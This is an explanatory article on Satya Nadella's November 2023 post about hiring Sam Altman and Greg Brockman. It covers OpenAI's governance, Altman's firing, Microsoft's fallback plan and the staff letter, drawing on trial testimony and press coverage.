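# Satya Nadella's November 2023 post on hiring Sam Altman and Greg Brockman

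## OpenAI's structure, Microsoft's stake and the firing of Sam Altman

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on Sunday 19 November 2023, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced on the social network X that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new artificial intelligence research team at Microsoft. Altman and Brockman had co-founded OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive the previous Friday, and Brockman, its president, had resigned the same day. The Microsoft plan lasted about two days, and by the night of 21 November Altman was set to return to OpenAI.

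Many of the private messages from those days became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, brought against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, points out that the exhibits are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims. But they show in some detail how Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the firing only minutes before Altman did.

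### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit they negotiated in advance. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

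Everyone who invested in or worked for the capped-profit company also signed an agreement that its duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold such a stake at one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI's nonprofit wholly owned a management company that controlled the strategy and daily running of the capped-profit company, according to the decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A majority of the nonprofit's board could therefore replace the chief executive without asking investors.

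At the start of November 2023 that board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, all worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority required four votes, so the independent directors could not remove Altman unless Brockman or Sutskever voted with them.

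### What Microsoft had bought

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, agreed to put in up to $2 billion more in March 2021, and added $10 billion in January 2023. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, quotes a Microsoft filing that describes the usual total of $13 billion as funding commitments. Part of the money flowed back to Microsoft, because OpenAI had to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and buy dedicated supercomputer capacity from the company. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected from the start that Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment. She wrote of the cap in July 2019 that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining". Press reports cited by the FTC staff put Microsoft's cap at $92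 billion by early 2025.

Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, though OpenAI could still use it and the deal excluded AGI. The licence allowed Microsoft to keep building products from OpenAI's existing technology whatever happened to OpenAI. Nadella has said that Microsoft could continue alone if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." But the licence gave Microsoft no control over the OpenAI researchers who would build the next models.

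Microsoft's formal power over OpenAI was narrower. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the consent of limited partners (the investors) who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of that capital, which in effect gave it a veto. According to the CMA, investors' votes under the 2023 agreements covered only the protections that financial investors typically get. A veto over mergers and similar decisions would not stop the board from replacing the chief executive.

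Microsoft also had no director on the nonprofit's board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it the right to appoint one, but it never did, and the January 2023 agreements did not include that right. It lost an informal link to the board in March 2023, when Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, left OpenAI's.

### The firing

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2023 Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. The next day she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman. "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck,"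 Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend. The directors told Altman at noon Pacific time, and OpenAI announced his firing immediately.

The CMA reviewed internal documents from both companies and found that nobody had consulted Microsoft about the decision and that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. It also concluded that the directors' reasons were unrelated to Microsoft or the partnership.

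The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in the announcement was that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. The directors gave no example, and employees, investors and reporters spent the weekend guessing what he had concealed.

The same announcement said that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. The directors had removed him from the board but had not fired him. He quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. Some coverage of the 2026 trial, including that of the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, wrongly says the board fired both men. By Friday night Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of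 research, and a handful of other researchers had also resigned, and Scott wrote of a "whole horde" of employees telling Altman and Brockman that they would follow.

### The directors' reasons and Altman's answer

Fuller explanations came later, many under oath. Sutskever testified that he had prepared a report on Altman's leadership at the request of other directors. Field describes it as a 52-page memo. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that the directors relied on it in part when they voted 4–0 to remove Altman. By some accounts, Murati had given Sutskever much of the material, including screenshots and records of text messages.

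Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns about a pattern of deceit, resistance to its oversight and manipulation of its processes. Former directors described similar concerns about Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

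The best-documented example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner and McCauley learned about from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was less surprised, being "used to the board not being very informed", but thought it exposed inadequate procedures for decisions that affected the mission. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. The two sides largely agree on what happened but disagree about whether a chief executive owed the board a warning.

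Murati said in her deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always". Yet she also testified that her criticisms of him were "completely management related", and the directors had not mentioned safety procedures when they announced the firing. Her testimony is therefore stronger evidence about Altman's honesty with colleagues and directors than about any particular danger from OpenAI's models.

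Altman has not accepted the accusation of dishonesty. In May 2026, Musk's lawyer asked him on the witness stand whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so." When the lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

### The weekend talks

Talks between Altman and the directors began almost at once. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning, Altman answered that he was on a call with the board. The CMA found that after the firing Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, and had very few direct contacts with the board, all between one Microsoft executive and one director.

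At 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott emailed Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, and other recipients including Nadella, Hood and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that republishes correspondence from public records, printed the email's opening under the heading *Microsoft CTO: Why the OpenAI board really fired Sam Altman*. In what he called "our best understanding", Scott attributed the firing to a growing conflict between Sutskever and Altman over "a variety of issues". He may have been right about the conflict, but he had little access to the independent directors, and his opening lines leave out the complaints about candour and oversight that they later gave as their reasons.

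By then Microsoft was also preparing a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., in case Altman needed somewhere to go, but the talks were still mainly about his return to OpenAI. Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, he and Murati exchanged 78 text messages, which became some of the best-known evidence of the trial. Altman reported that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". He and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that it was time to prepare a "plan b". "Configuration" probably refers to the make-up of a new board, since Altman's supporters wanted the directors who had fired him to leave.

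The directors had chosen Murati to replace Altman, but she had since rehired him, and she told Altman that D'Angelo knew this. According to Toner, Murati had said that she did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said that Murati was waiting "to see which way the wind would blow" and had failed to grasp "that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the decision herself by telling the staff how far her own complaints had contributed to the firing.

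Late in the talks Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, because "satya and others" were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she wrote. "Sam this is very bad." (Field puts this at about 2:30 on Monday morning, which cannot be Pacific time, because the board had named its new chief executive and Nadella had published his post before midnight on Sunday in California.) Altman asked to join the directors' meeting, and Murati told him that they did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps" and worried about lawsuits. Murati replied that the directors had given her all their reasons why he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back."

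The messages contain no clear answer. The directors may have wanted him back only on terms that he would not accept, or they may have changed their minds. Murati thought they would not give way. She told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". In a statement that Sunday, the board said that it "firmly stands by its decision" and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not signing it.

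The directors wanted a new chief executive other than Murati in place that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Shear became the third person to lead OpenAI in three days. The next morning, Meyer (2023) wondered in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* whether Shear too would be temporary. Murati, who wanted the decision reversed, had already written to Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

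## What Nadella posted and the plan behind it

Nadella already had an alternative, because Microsoft's senior executives had sketched three responses on a video call on the Friday of the firing. Plan A was to support Murati as interim chief executive and find out whether the board would explain or reverse its decision. Plan B was to press for Altman's return and for new directors, using Microsoft's leverage, which included billions of dollars it had pledged to OpenAI but not yet paid. Plan C was to hire Altman and his most talented colleagues and in effect rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, which would own whatever they invented and could sell it to others.

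### Microsoft RAI Inc.

The first sign of Plan C in the court exhibits may be a text Nadella sent Altman on Saturday morning, while Altman was talking to the board. "Call when done," he wrote. "I have one idea." He did not describe the idea, but by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary.

At 8:25 p.m. Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. GeekWire found the message among the exhibits. The subsidiary was Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stood for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and Microsoft could file the papers as soon as the Washington secretary of state's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that the company could then put money into the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and that it was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head". Altman answered "kk".

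Neither man committed himself in this exchange. Smith's "if" left the decision open, and "kk", from someone still negotiating his return to OpenAI, reads more like an acknowledgement than an acceptance. Smith's message shows that the papers for the subsidiary were still waiting to be filed on the evening after the firing, although Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that Microsoft had already established it by that morning. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, writes more cautiously that Nadella had lawyers drawing up the paperwork by 18 November.

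### The $25 billion estimate

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that absorbing the OpenAI team would have cost roughly $25 billion. The number seems to have come from OpenAI's side, though GeekWire describes it as Microsoft's calculation. *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, quotes a report by the news site The Information about text messages that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent to Altman and Nadella. Lightcap wrote that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion without Sutskever's stake, or $29 billion with the part of it he had already earned.

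According to The Information's chronology, Lightcap wrote the day before Altman's reinstatement, which would be Monday 20 November. If so, Nadella published his post before he had this figure.

Microsoft would have had to match both the pay of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees and the stakes in OpenAI that they would give up by leaving, including unvested equity. Lightcap's lower total, $25 billion, works out at about $32 million per employee and was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. The higher total was $4 billion more because it included Sutskever's vested stake, which was worth more than 120 times the average for everyone else.

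These stakes were hard to price because nobody at OpenAI held ordinary shares. Employees had units that entitled them to part of the company's future profits, and a unit's value depended on what a buyer thought the whole company was worth. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, an organised sale in which outside investors buy employees' stakes, and Fortune (2023) reported that it valued the company at $86 billion. The $29 billion figure is about a third of that, a believable share for the staff to hold. This is a simpler explanation than Siegler's. He notes that $29 billion was also OpenAI's valuation in earlier sales of employee stakes, and suggests that Microsoft was treating the staff's holdings as if they were the entire company. The quoted messages do not include the valuation Lightcap used.

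### The text and its two dates

Nadella published the post at 11:53 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 19 November, according to Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote within hours. It was then 2:53 a.m. on Monday 20 November on the American east coast. Microsoft, based near Seattle, used the Sunday date on its own copy, while most news organisations, including the public broadcaster NPR, used Monday's. NPR's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (Allyn, 2023) put the time at just before 3 a.m. Eastern.

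The post has four sentences, which Microsoft preserved on its corporate blog as Nadella (2023), *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*. He first reaffirmed the partnership with OpenAI and his confidence in Microsoft's product plans, its announcements that week at its Ignite conference, and its support for customers and partners. He then welcomed Shear and the rest of OpenAI's new leadership, and said he looked forward to "getting to know" them. In the third sentence, he announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", "will be joining Microsoft" to run a new team for advanced AI research. He ended by promising to move quickly to provide "the resources needed for their success".

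The order makes sense because Microsoft's customers were building on OpenAI's models and had watched OpenAI's leadership change twice in three days. Nadella had tried to reassure them on Friday, when he wrote that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under a long-term agreement and was committed "to Mira and the team". By Sunday night Shear had replaced Murati, and Nadella named him in the new post. Instead of repeating the line about full access, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring the two best-known people OpenAI had just lost.

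Nadella was also trying to stay on good terms with both OpenAI and Altman. In consecutive sentences, he welcomed OpenAI's new chief executive and announced that he was hiring Altman, along with an unspecified number of OpenAI employees.

Nadella did not mention Microsoft RAI Inc., the terms of employment or a start date. He did not name the "colleagues" or say how many there were, though Jakub Pachocki and the other researchers who had resigned on Friday were obvious candidates. He also did not offer jobs to everyone at OpenAI, a promise Microsoft made only later. But he attached no condition to "will be joining", so readers could reasonably take the hire as settled.

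### The replies and the share price

Altman shared the post with the words "the mission continues". Brockman wrote, "We are going to build something new and it will be incredible." In a reply to Altman, Nadella added that Altman would be "CEO of this new group", a detail missing from the original announcement. CRN's *OpenAI’s Former CEO Joins Microsoft To Continue AI ‘Mission’* (2023) reproduced the reply.

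The title implied considerable independence. Nadella wrote that Microsoft had learned how to give founders room to build "independent identities and cultures within Microsoft", and cited the software-hosting service GitHub, the games studio Mojang and the professional network LinkedIn. Microsoft had bought all three as working businesses, whereas Altman's group would have started with people but no company. The promise of independence also addressed an old worry among Microsoft's executives, who had come to believe that a company with more than 200,000 employees was too slow and bureaucratic for this kind of research. That belief was part of the reason they had invested in OpenAI. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had disagreed at the time, and according to Nadella's deposition wanted the company "to just do our own". Under Plan C, OpenAI's people would have done the work inside Microsoft.

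Investors liked the news. Microsoft's shares had fallen 1.7% on Friday, when OpenAI announced the firing an hour before the New York market closed. On Monday they rose 2.1% to a record close of $377.44, according to CNN's *Microsoft stock hits all-time high after hiring former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Fortune calculated that Microsoft had gained $63 billion in market value by midday, more than twice what Lightcap thought the staff would cost, though the price slipped a little before the close.

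Nadella posted about six and a half hours before trading began, which was useful to Microsoft. The board had confirmed on Sunday that Altman would not return, leaving the company facing what Robison (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, called a "potentially calamitous market open". Nadella has explained the offer in terms of staff, rivals and customers, and the share price may mainly have affected when he announced it.

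### Whether Microsoft had hired them

In a statement on 21 November, which Microsoft placed above Nadella's post on the same page, Altman wrote as though he had made up his mind to join Microsoft. He referred to the time "when i decided to join msft on sun evening" and said it was clearly the best path for him and the team. By then he was returning to OpenAI and had reason to present the whole weekend as loyalty to his colleagues. Still, the statement fits other accounts of that night, in which Nadella formally invited Altman and Brockman to lead the new lab and both accepted.

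Headlines that said Microsoft had hired Altman were premature, because accepting an invitation is not the same as taking a job. Siegler reports that Nadella had offers drawn up for Altman and Brockman, but the coverage of the exhibits and the trial mentions no signed contract, and no one from OpenAI is known to have started work in the new group. The Information wrote of the wider plan to take on OpenAI's staff that the hires "never happened". Altman himself described joining Microsoft as a move he had not made when he testified in May 2026. He told the jury that working there would have paid him very well and given him a "much easier life", as Luciano-Adams (2026) recounts in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

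Alternatively, Nadella may never have meant to hire Altman and Brockman, and may have posted only to frighten the board into taking Altman back. He did prefer that result, and said in his deposition that "in a world of bad choices" the hire "was definitely not my preferred thing". But he thought hiring them was better than seeing OpenAI's researchers leave for Microsoft's competitors, which he called "the worst outcome".

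He gave a similar account at trial, telling the jury that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival company or joining Google or xAI, Musk's AI company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He also worried about employees getting "picked off by these recruiters". He had some reason to worry, since the leaders of Google and Meta were calling Altman and Brockman, according to Siegler.

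Nadella testified that he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", because a mass departure would hurt both companies. This is harder to accept than his other explanations, because he was offering jobs to the chief executive the board had just fired and to unnamed colleagues.

Musk was suing Microsoft for its part in these events when Nadella testified, so it was in Nadella's interest to describe the offer as defensive. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. His account of his motives does fit what Microsoft did at the time. Its executives had ranked the hire third on Friday, and Nadella announced it only after the talks had failed and the board had appointed Shear. Microsoft also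 did more than a bluff required. Its lawyers prepared a subsidiary that Nadella didn't mention in the post, and the company afterwards began getting offices ready for hundreds of people.

The post is best described as a firm intention that Nadella would happily abandon if the board changed its mind. He had given Altman a fallback option, which in negotiation means what a party will get if the talks fail. Such an option strengthens a negotiator whether or not anyone hopes to use it, and it works best when it is genuine.

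### Thompson's reading and the practical obstacles

Thompson thought the news was "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". He reasoned that Microsoft's licence was permanent and included the source code and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but that the company had no guarantee of having people who could develop the technology further. Much of OpenAI's talent now seemed likely to follow Altman. Microsoft would own outright whatever those people built, and the licence would give it access to the work of those who stayed. He wrote that one could make the case that Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0 and zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit".

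Thompson thought the board had been within its rights, since its duty was to a mission and not to shareholders. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so the directors had no leverage once Microsoft sided with Altman. Thompson had long praised Nadella's strategy, but he admitted that over the weekend it had come to seem "absurd" for Microsoft to have staked so much on a partner with no duty to make a profit. Nadella's post appeared to rescue that strategy.

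Thompson was right about the board's dependence on Microsoft, but his price of zero was too low. He wrote before anyone outside the two companies knew of the $25 billion estimate, which covered only employees. Altman held no equity in OpenAI for Microsoft to match, so Microsoft would presumably have had to pay him in some other way. OpenAI's other investors would have seen the company lose its staff to its largest backer, and Siegler thinks Microsoft would probably have paid them something to head off lawsuits. He puts the full cost at $30 billion to $35 billion. He compares the plan to Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the AI start-up Inflection, in which Microsoft hired much of the staff without buying the company and the investors received money.

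Hiring OpenAI's staff would also have damaged Microsoft's investment, because its claim on OpenAI's profits would have been worth little without the people expected to earn them. ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million weekly users, would have stayed with OpenAI, and Thompson himself called it OpenAI's "trump card". Microsoft's products also ran on OpenAI's models, and someone would have had to keep those working while a new team got started.

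The plan also carried some antitrust risk. Fortune (2023) argued on 22 November that Microsoft's minority stake in the capped-profit company gave competition regulators little to object to, but that this might have changed if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft. Hiring nearly all of a company's employees while holding a licence to its technology is close to a merger in substance, though not formally one. Microsoft's executives later concluded that the move could have led to government intervention and long, expensive litigation.

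Lightcap had worked out what Sutskever's stake would cost, but Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, who was to run the new group. Siegler doubts that Microsoft would have hired Sutskever.

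## The staff letter and the shift in bargaining power

On Monday morning, a few hours after Nadella's post, OpenAI's employees began circulating a letter to the nonprofit board. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By that night almost the whole company had signed.

### The charges and the demands

The employees first complained about how the directors had fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They wrote that this conduct showed the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". According to the letter, OpenAI's executives had repeatedly asked for specific facts but had never received written evidence. The employees also accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati against the company's interests. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*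 printed the letter in full.

Written evidence did exist, in Sutskever's memo and the screenshots Murati had given him for it. Both had helped to assemble this evidence, yet both signed the letter complaining that evidence was missing. The complaint was fair for the rest of the staff. Even Shear, the board's choice as chief executive, wrote on Monday that the process and communications around the firing had gone "very badly". He promised an independent investigation within 30 days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*.

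The letter's most damaging charge was that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever largely confirmed this in an October 2025 deposition. He recalled a meeting at which the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would contradict its mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and he remembered her wording as even more direct than the letter's.

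Her answer is defensible as a reading of OpenAI's founding purpose, since the company was only a means to the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, though not the ones OpenAI was in. But employees with careers and savings tied up in the company now read that its directors might let it fail.

The signatories wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman, after which every current director would resign. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit anyone to leaving. They then gave the board an ultimatum with no specific date, writing that they would "take this step imminently" if it refused.

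### The promise of jobs for everyone

The threat rested on the employees' claim that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Nadella had promised much less in his post. He had named Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", which could have meant a dozen researchers. The employees were now saying that Microsoft had offered jobs to about 770 people.

They also described Altman's new group as a Microsoft "subsidiary", a word Nadella had not used in his post. The drafters had probably heard about Microsoft RAI Inc. from someone at Microsoft or close to Altman. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter.

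Microsoft at first declined to comment on the promise of jobs for OpenAI's employees. Scott, its chief technology officer, then confirmed the promise on X, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff*. Nadella also confirmed it on the podcast On With Kara Swisher. When Swisher, a technology journalist, asked whether Microsoft had made the promise, he replied, "That's correct. We said, 'Yeah, anyone who wants to join us …'"

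### Counting the signatures

Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because people kept signing all day. WIRED first counted 490, or 64% of the staff, and AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* still gives that figure. NBC News then counted about 667, according to AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023). A later version of WIRED's article raised the count to more than 730.

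The letter's final total was 745 or 747 signatures, about 97% of staff. The Financial Times attributed the higher figure to people it said had direct knowledge, in a report The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

Reporters also disagreed about the size of the company. Shontell put it at about 700 employees, while most others put it at 770, so her early count of more than 500 signatures looks like a larger share of the staff. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an OpenAI employee. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter.

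### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, but he signed the letter, which demanded his own resignation. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that morning, though he did not say he would leave the board.

He had badly misjudged his colleagues. He said in his deposition that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way" about the firing. Over the weekend they pressed him to change his mind, and Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him at the office.

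At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever said he had reversed his position because he felt that "the company would be destroyed" if he did not support Altman's return (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). According to Piedmont Exedra, he called the move "a Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football. He still defended his original reasons for the vote, so he seems to have changed his mind about the consequences of firing Altman but not about Altman himself.

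Money is another possible motive. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Asked in his deposition whether he had worried that weekend about losing his equity, he answered, "I was not concerned." Nobody can check that, but his explanation at trial matches what he wrote on the day, when he promised to do everything he could "to reunite the company".

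After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes, but they had lost the support of the only remaining member who worked at OpenAI. Shontell thought D'Angelo was the next most likely to switch, which would have produced a tie.

### What each side could fall back on

Before the post, the directors had a poor but bearable fallback. If talks with Altman failed, they would still have a chief executive, OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. They could expect some resignations, but Altman had no company for people to join, so employees would probably have left a few at a time.

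The directors had also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was, and that it failed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Toner disputes part of this, saying in a reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute that she did not arrange the board's call with Anthropic and does not remember the others supporting a merger. The talks were brief, and by Monday the directors had no merger partner.

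After the post and the letter, OpenAI's directors might be left running a company with a few dozen employees if they reached no deal. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Customers were already approaching the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI could no longer serve them.

Altman's own position improved at once, because he could now reject the directors' terms without giving up his work on AI. Investors such as Vinod Khosla seemed ready to fund a new company, but Altman would have had to find computing power and rebuild OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the technology. Nadella also said that Altman could keep his side projects, which included nuclear energy and cryptocurrency ventures.

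The largest change for employees was that they could leave together. An employee who resigned alone risked losing unvested equity and, in some cases, the right to stay in the United States. Other companies were already trying to recruit them one by one. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection wrote, "Come run with us!" Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, and extended the offer to employees whose visas were at risk. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) found no other offer as bold, though leaders of AI companies were advertising jobs, including some at Meta and Nvidia.

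These offers gave individuals somewhere to go, but accepting them would have split up the team. At Microsoft they could all work together under the same boss, and everyone was assured a job. Microsoft had also agreed verbally to match their pay, according to Best of AI, a news digest.

Most employees still had a strong financial reason to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI, whatever they thought of his character. The $86 billion tender offer, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell called it "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive had paused its investment within hours of the firing and suggested it would go ahead only if he came back.

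Nadella's offer also gave OpenAI's venture investors a reason to fight harder for Altman's reinstatement, because it threatened their money. They could have backed an independent company run by Altman, but they could not buy into a Microsoft division. Shontell thought Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive might see their stakes in OpenAI fall to zero. By the end of Monday, some investors were exploring legal action against the board, and Khosla had called on Shear to quit.

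Microsoft had made sure it would keep working with Altman wherever he went, but hiring him would be expensive. Microsoft would have to pay for the new staff, its investment in OpenAI would lose value, and, as Shontell pointed out, it might still owe OpenAI billions under existing agreements. Its own employees were also angry, after a year of layoffs, frozen salaries and smaller bonuses. One told Business Insider that the plan would create "different classes of employees".

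The post therefore strengthened Altman's position most. Employees, investors and Microsoft would all do better if he returned to OpenAI, and only three directors opposed it.

### Nadella's interviews

Nadella gave several interviews that Monday and refused to commit to the outcome he had announced the night before. In one, transcribed by CNBC (2023), he was asked whether Altman would be a Microsoft employee. He said he wanted Altman and Brockman to have "a fantastic home if they're not going to be in OpenAI". He also said that it was up to the staff and OpenAI's board and management to decide where the staff went, and that he was "open to both options".

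He was no clearer when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked whether Altman currently worked for Microsoft. "Irrespective to where Sam is, he is working with Microsoft," he replied (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Altman also kept both possibilities open in public, writing on X that his and Nadella's top priority was to ensure that OpenAI "continues to thrive". Private texts show that Nadella had suggested those words in place of Altman's "save openai".

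Nadella was firmer about governance. He told CNBC that something had to change, and told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad". He told Swisher that Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this", but also that he had been comfortable working with OpenAI under its existing board. He did not publicly ask for a board seat or for the directors to leave. His remarks still put pressure on the directors, who had acted without consulting Microsoft, because they showed that he would not accept this a second time.

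When CNBC's Jon Fortt suggested that Microsoft would come out of the crisis with more leverage, Nadella said, "I don't think of this as leverage," but in the next sentence he mentioned "all of the dependency OpenAI has on Microsoft". Whatever Nadella called it, Microsoft had leverage if OpenAI could not easily do without its computers and money.

Nadella's best-known remark came in the Swisher interview. He said the partnership was not "hands off": "We are below them, above them, around them." In May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about the remark in front of the jury, because it sounded like a claim to control OpenAI. According to Courthouse News, Nadella answered that he had meant the technology, and that he had wanted to give people confidence that Microsoft had "agency" and that its position would survive if OpenAI collapsed.

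The original interview mostly supports him. He went straight on to list technical work, including infrastructure, tools and "kernel optimizations" (tuning the low-level software that runs models on chips). But Swisher had just asked about the $13 billion, and he began his answer by saying that the investment gave Microsoft "significant rights". He described the technical involvement to show that Microsoft could not easily be pushed aside.

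### What moved the staff

OpenAI's employees were in revolt before Nadella posted. Senior researchers had resigned on Friday. On Saturday night most of the staff, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, many of them with heart emojis. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, called it "the night of a hundred hearts". Murati's message to Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" suggests that the board had heard the threat of mass resignation by Sunday night.

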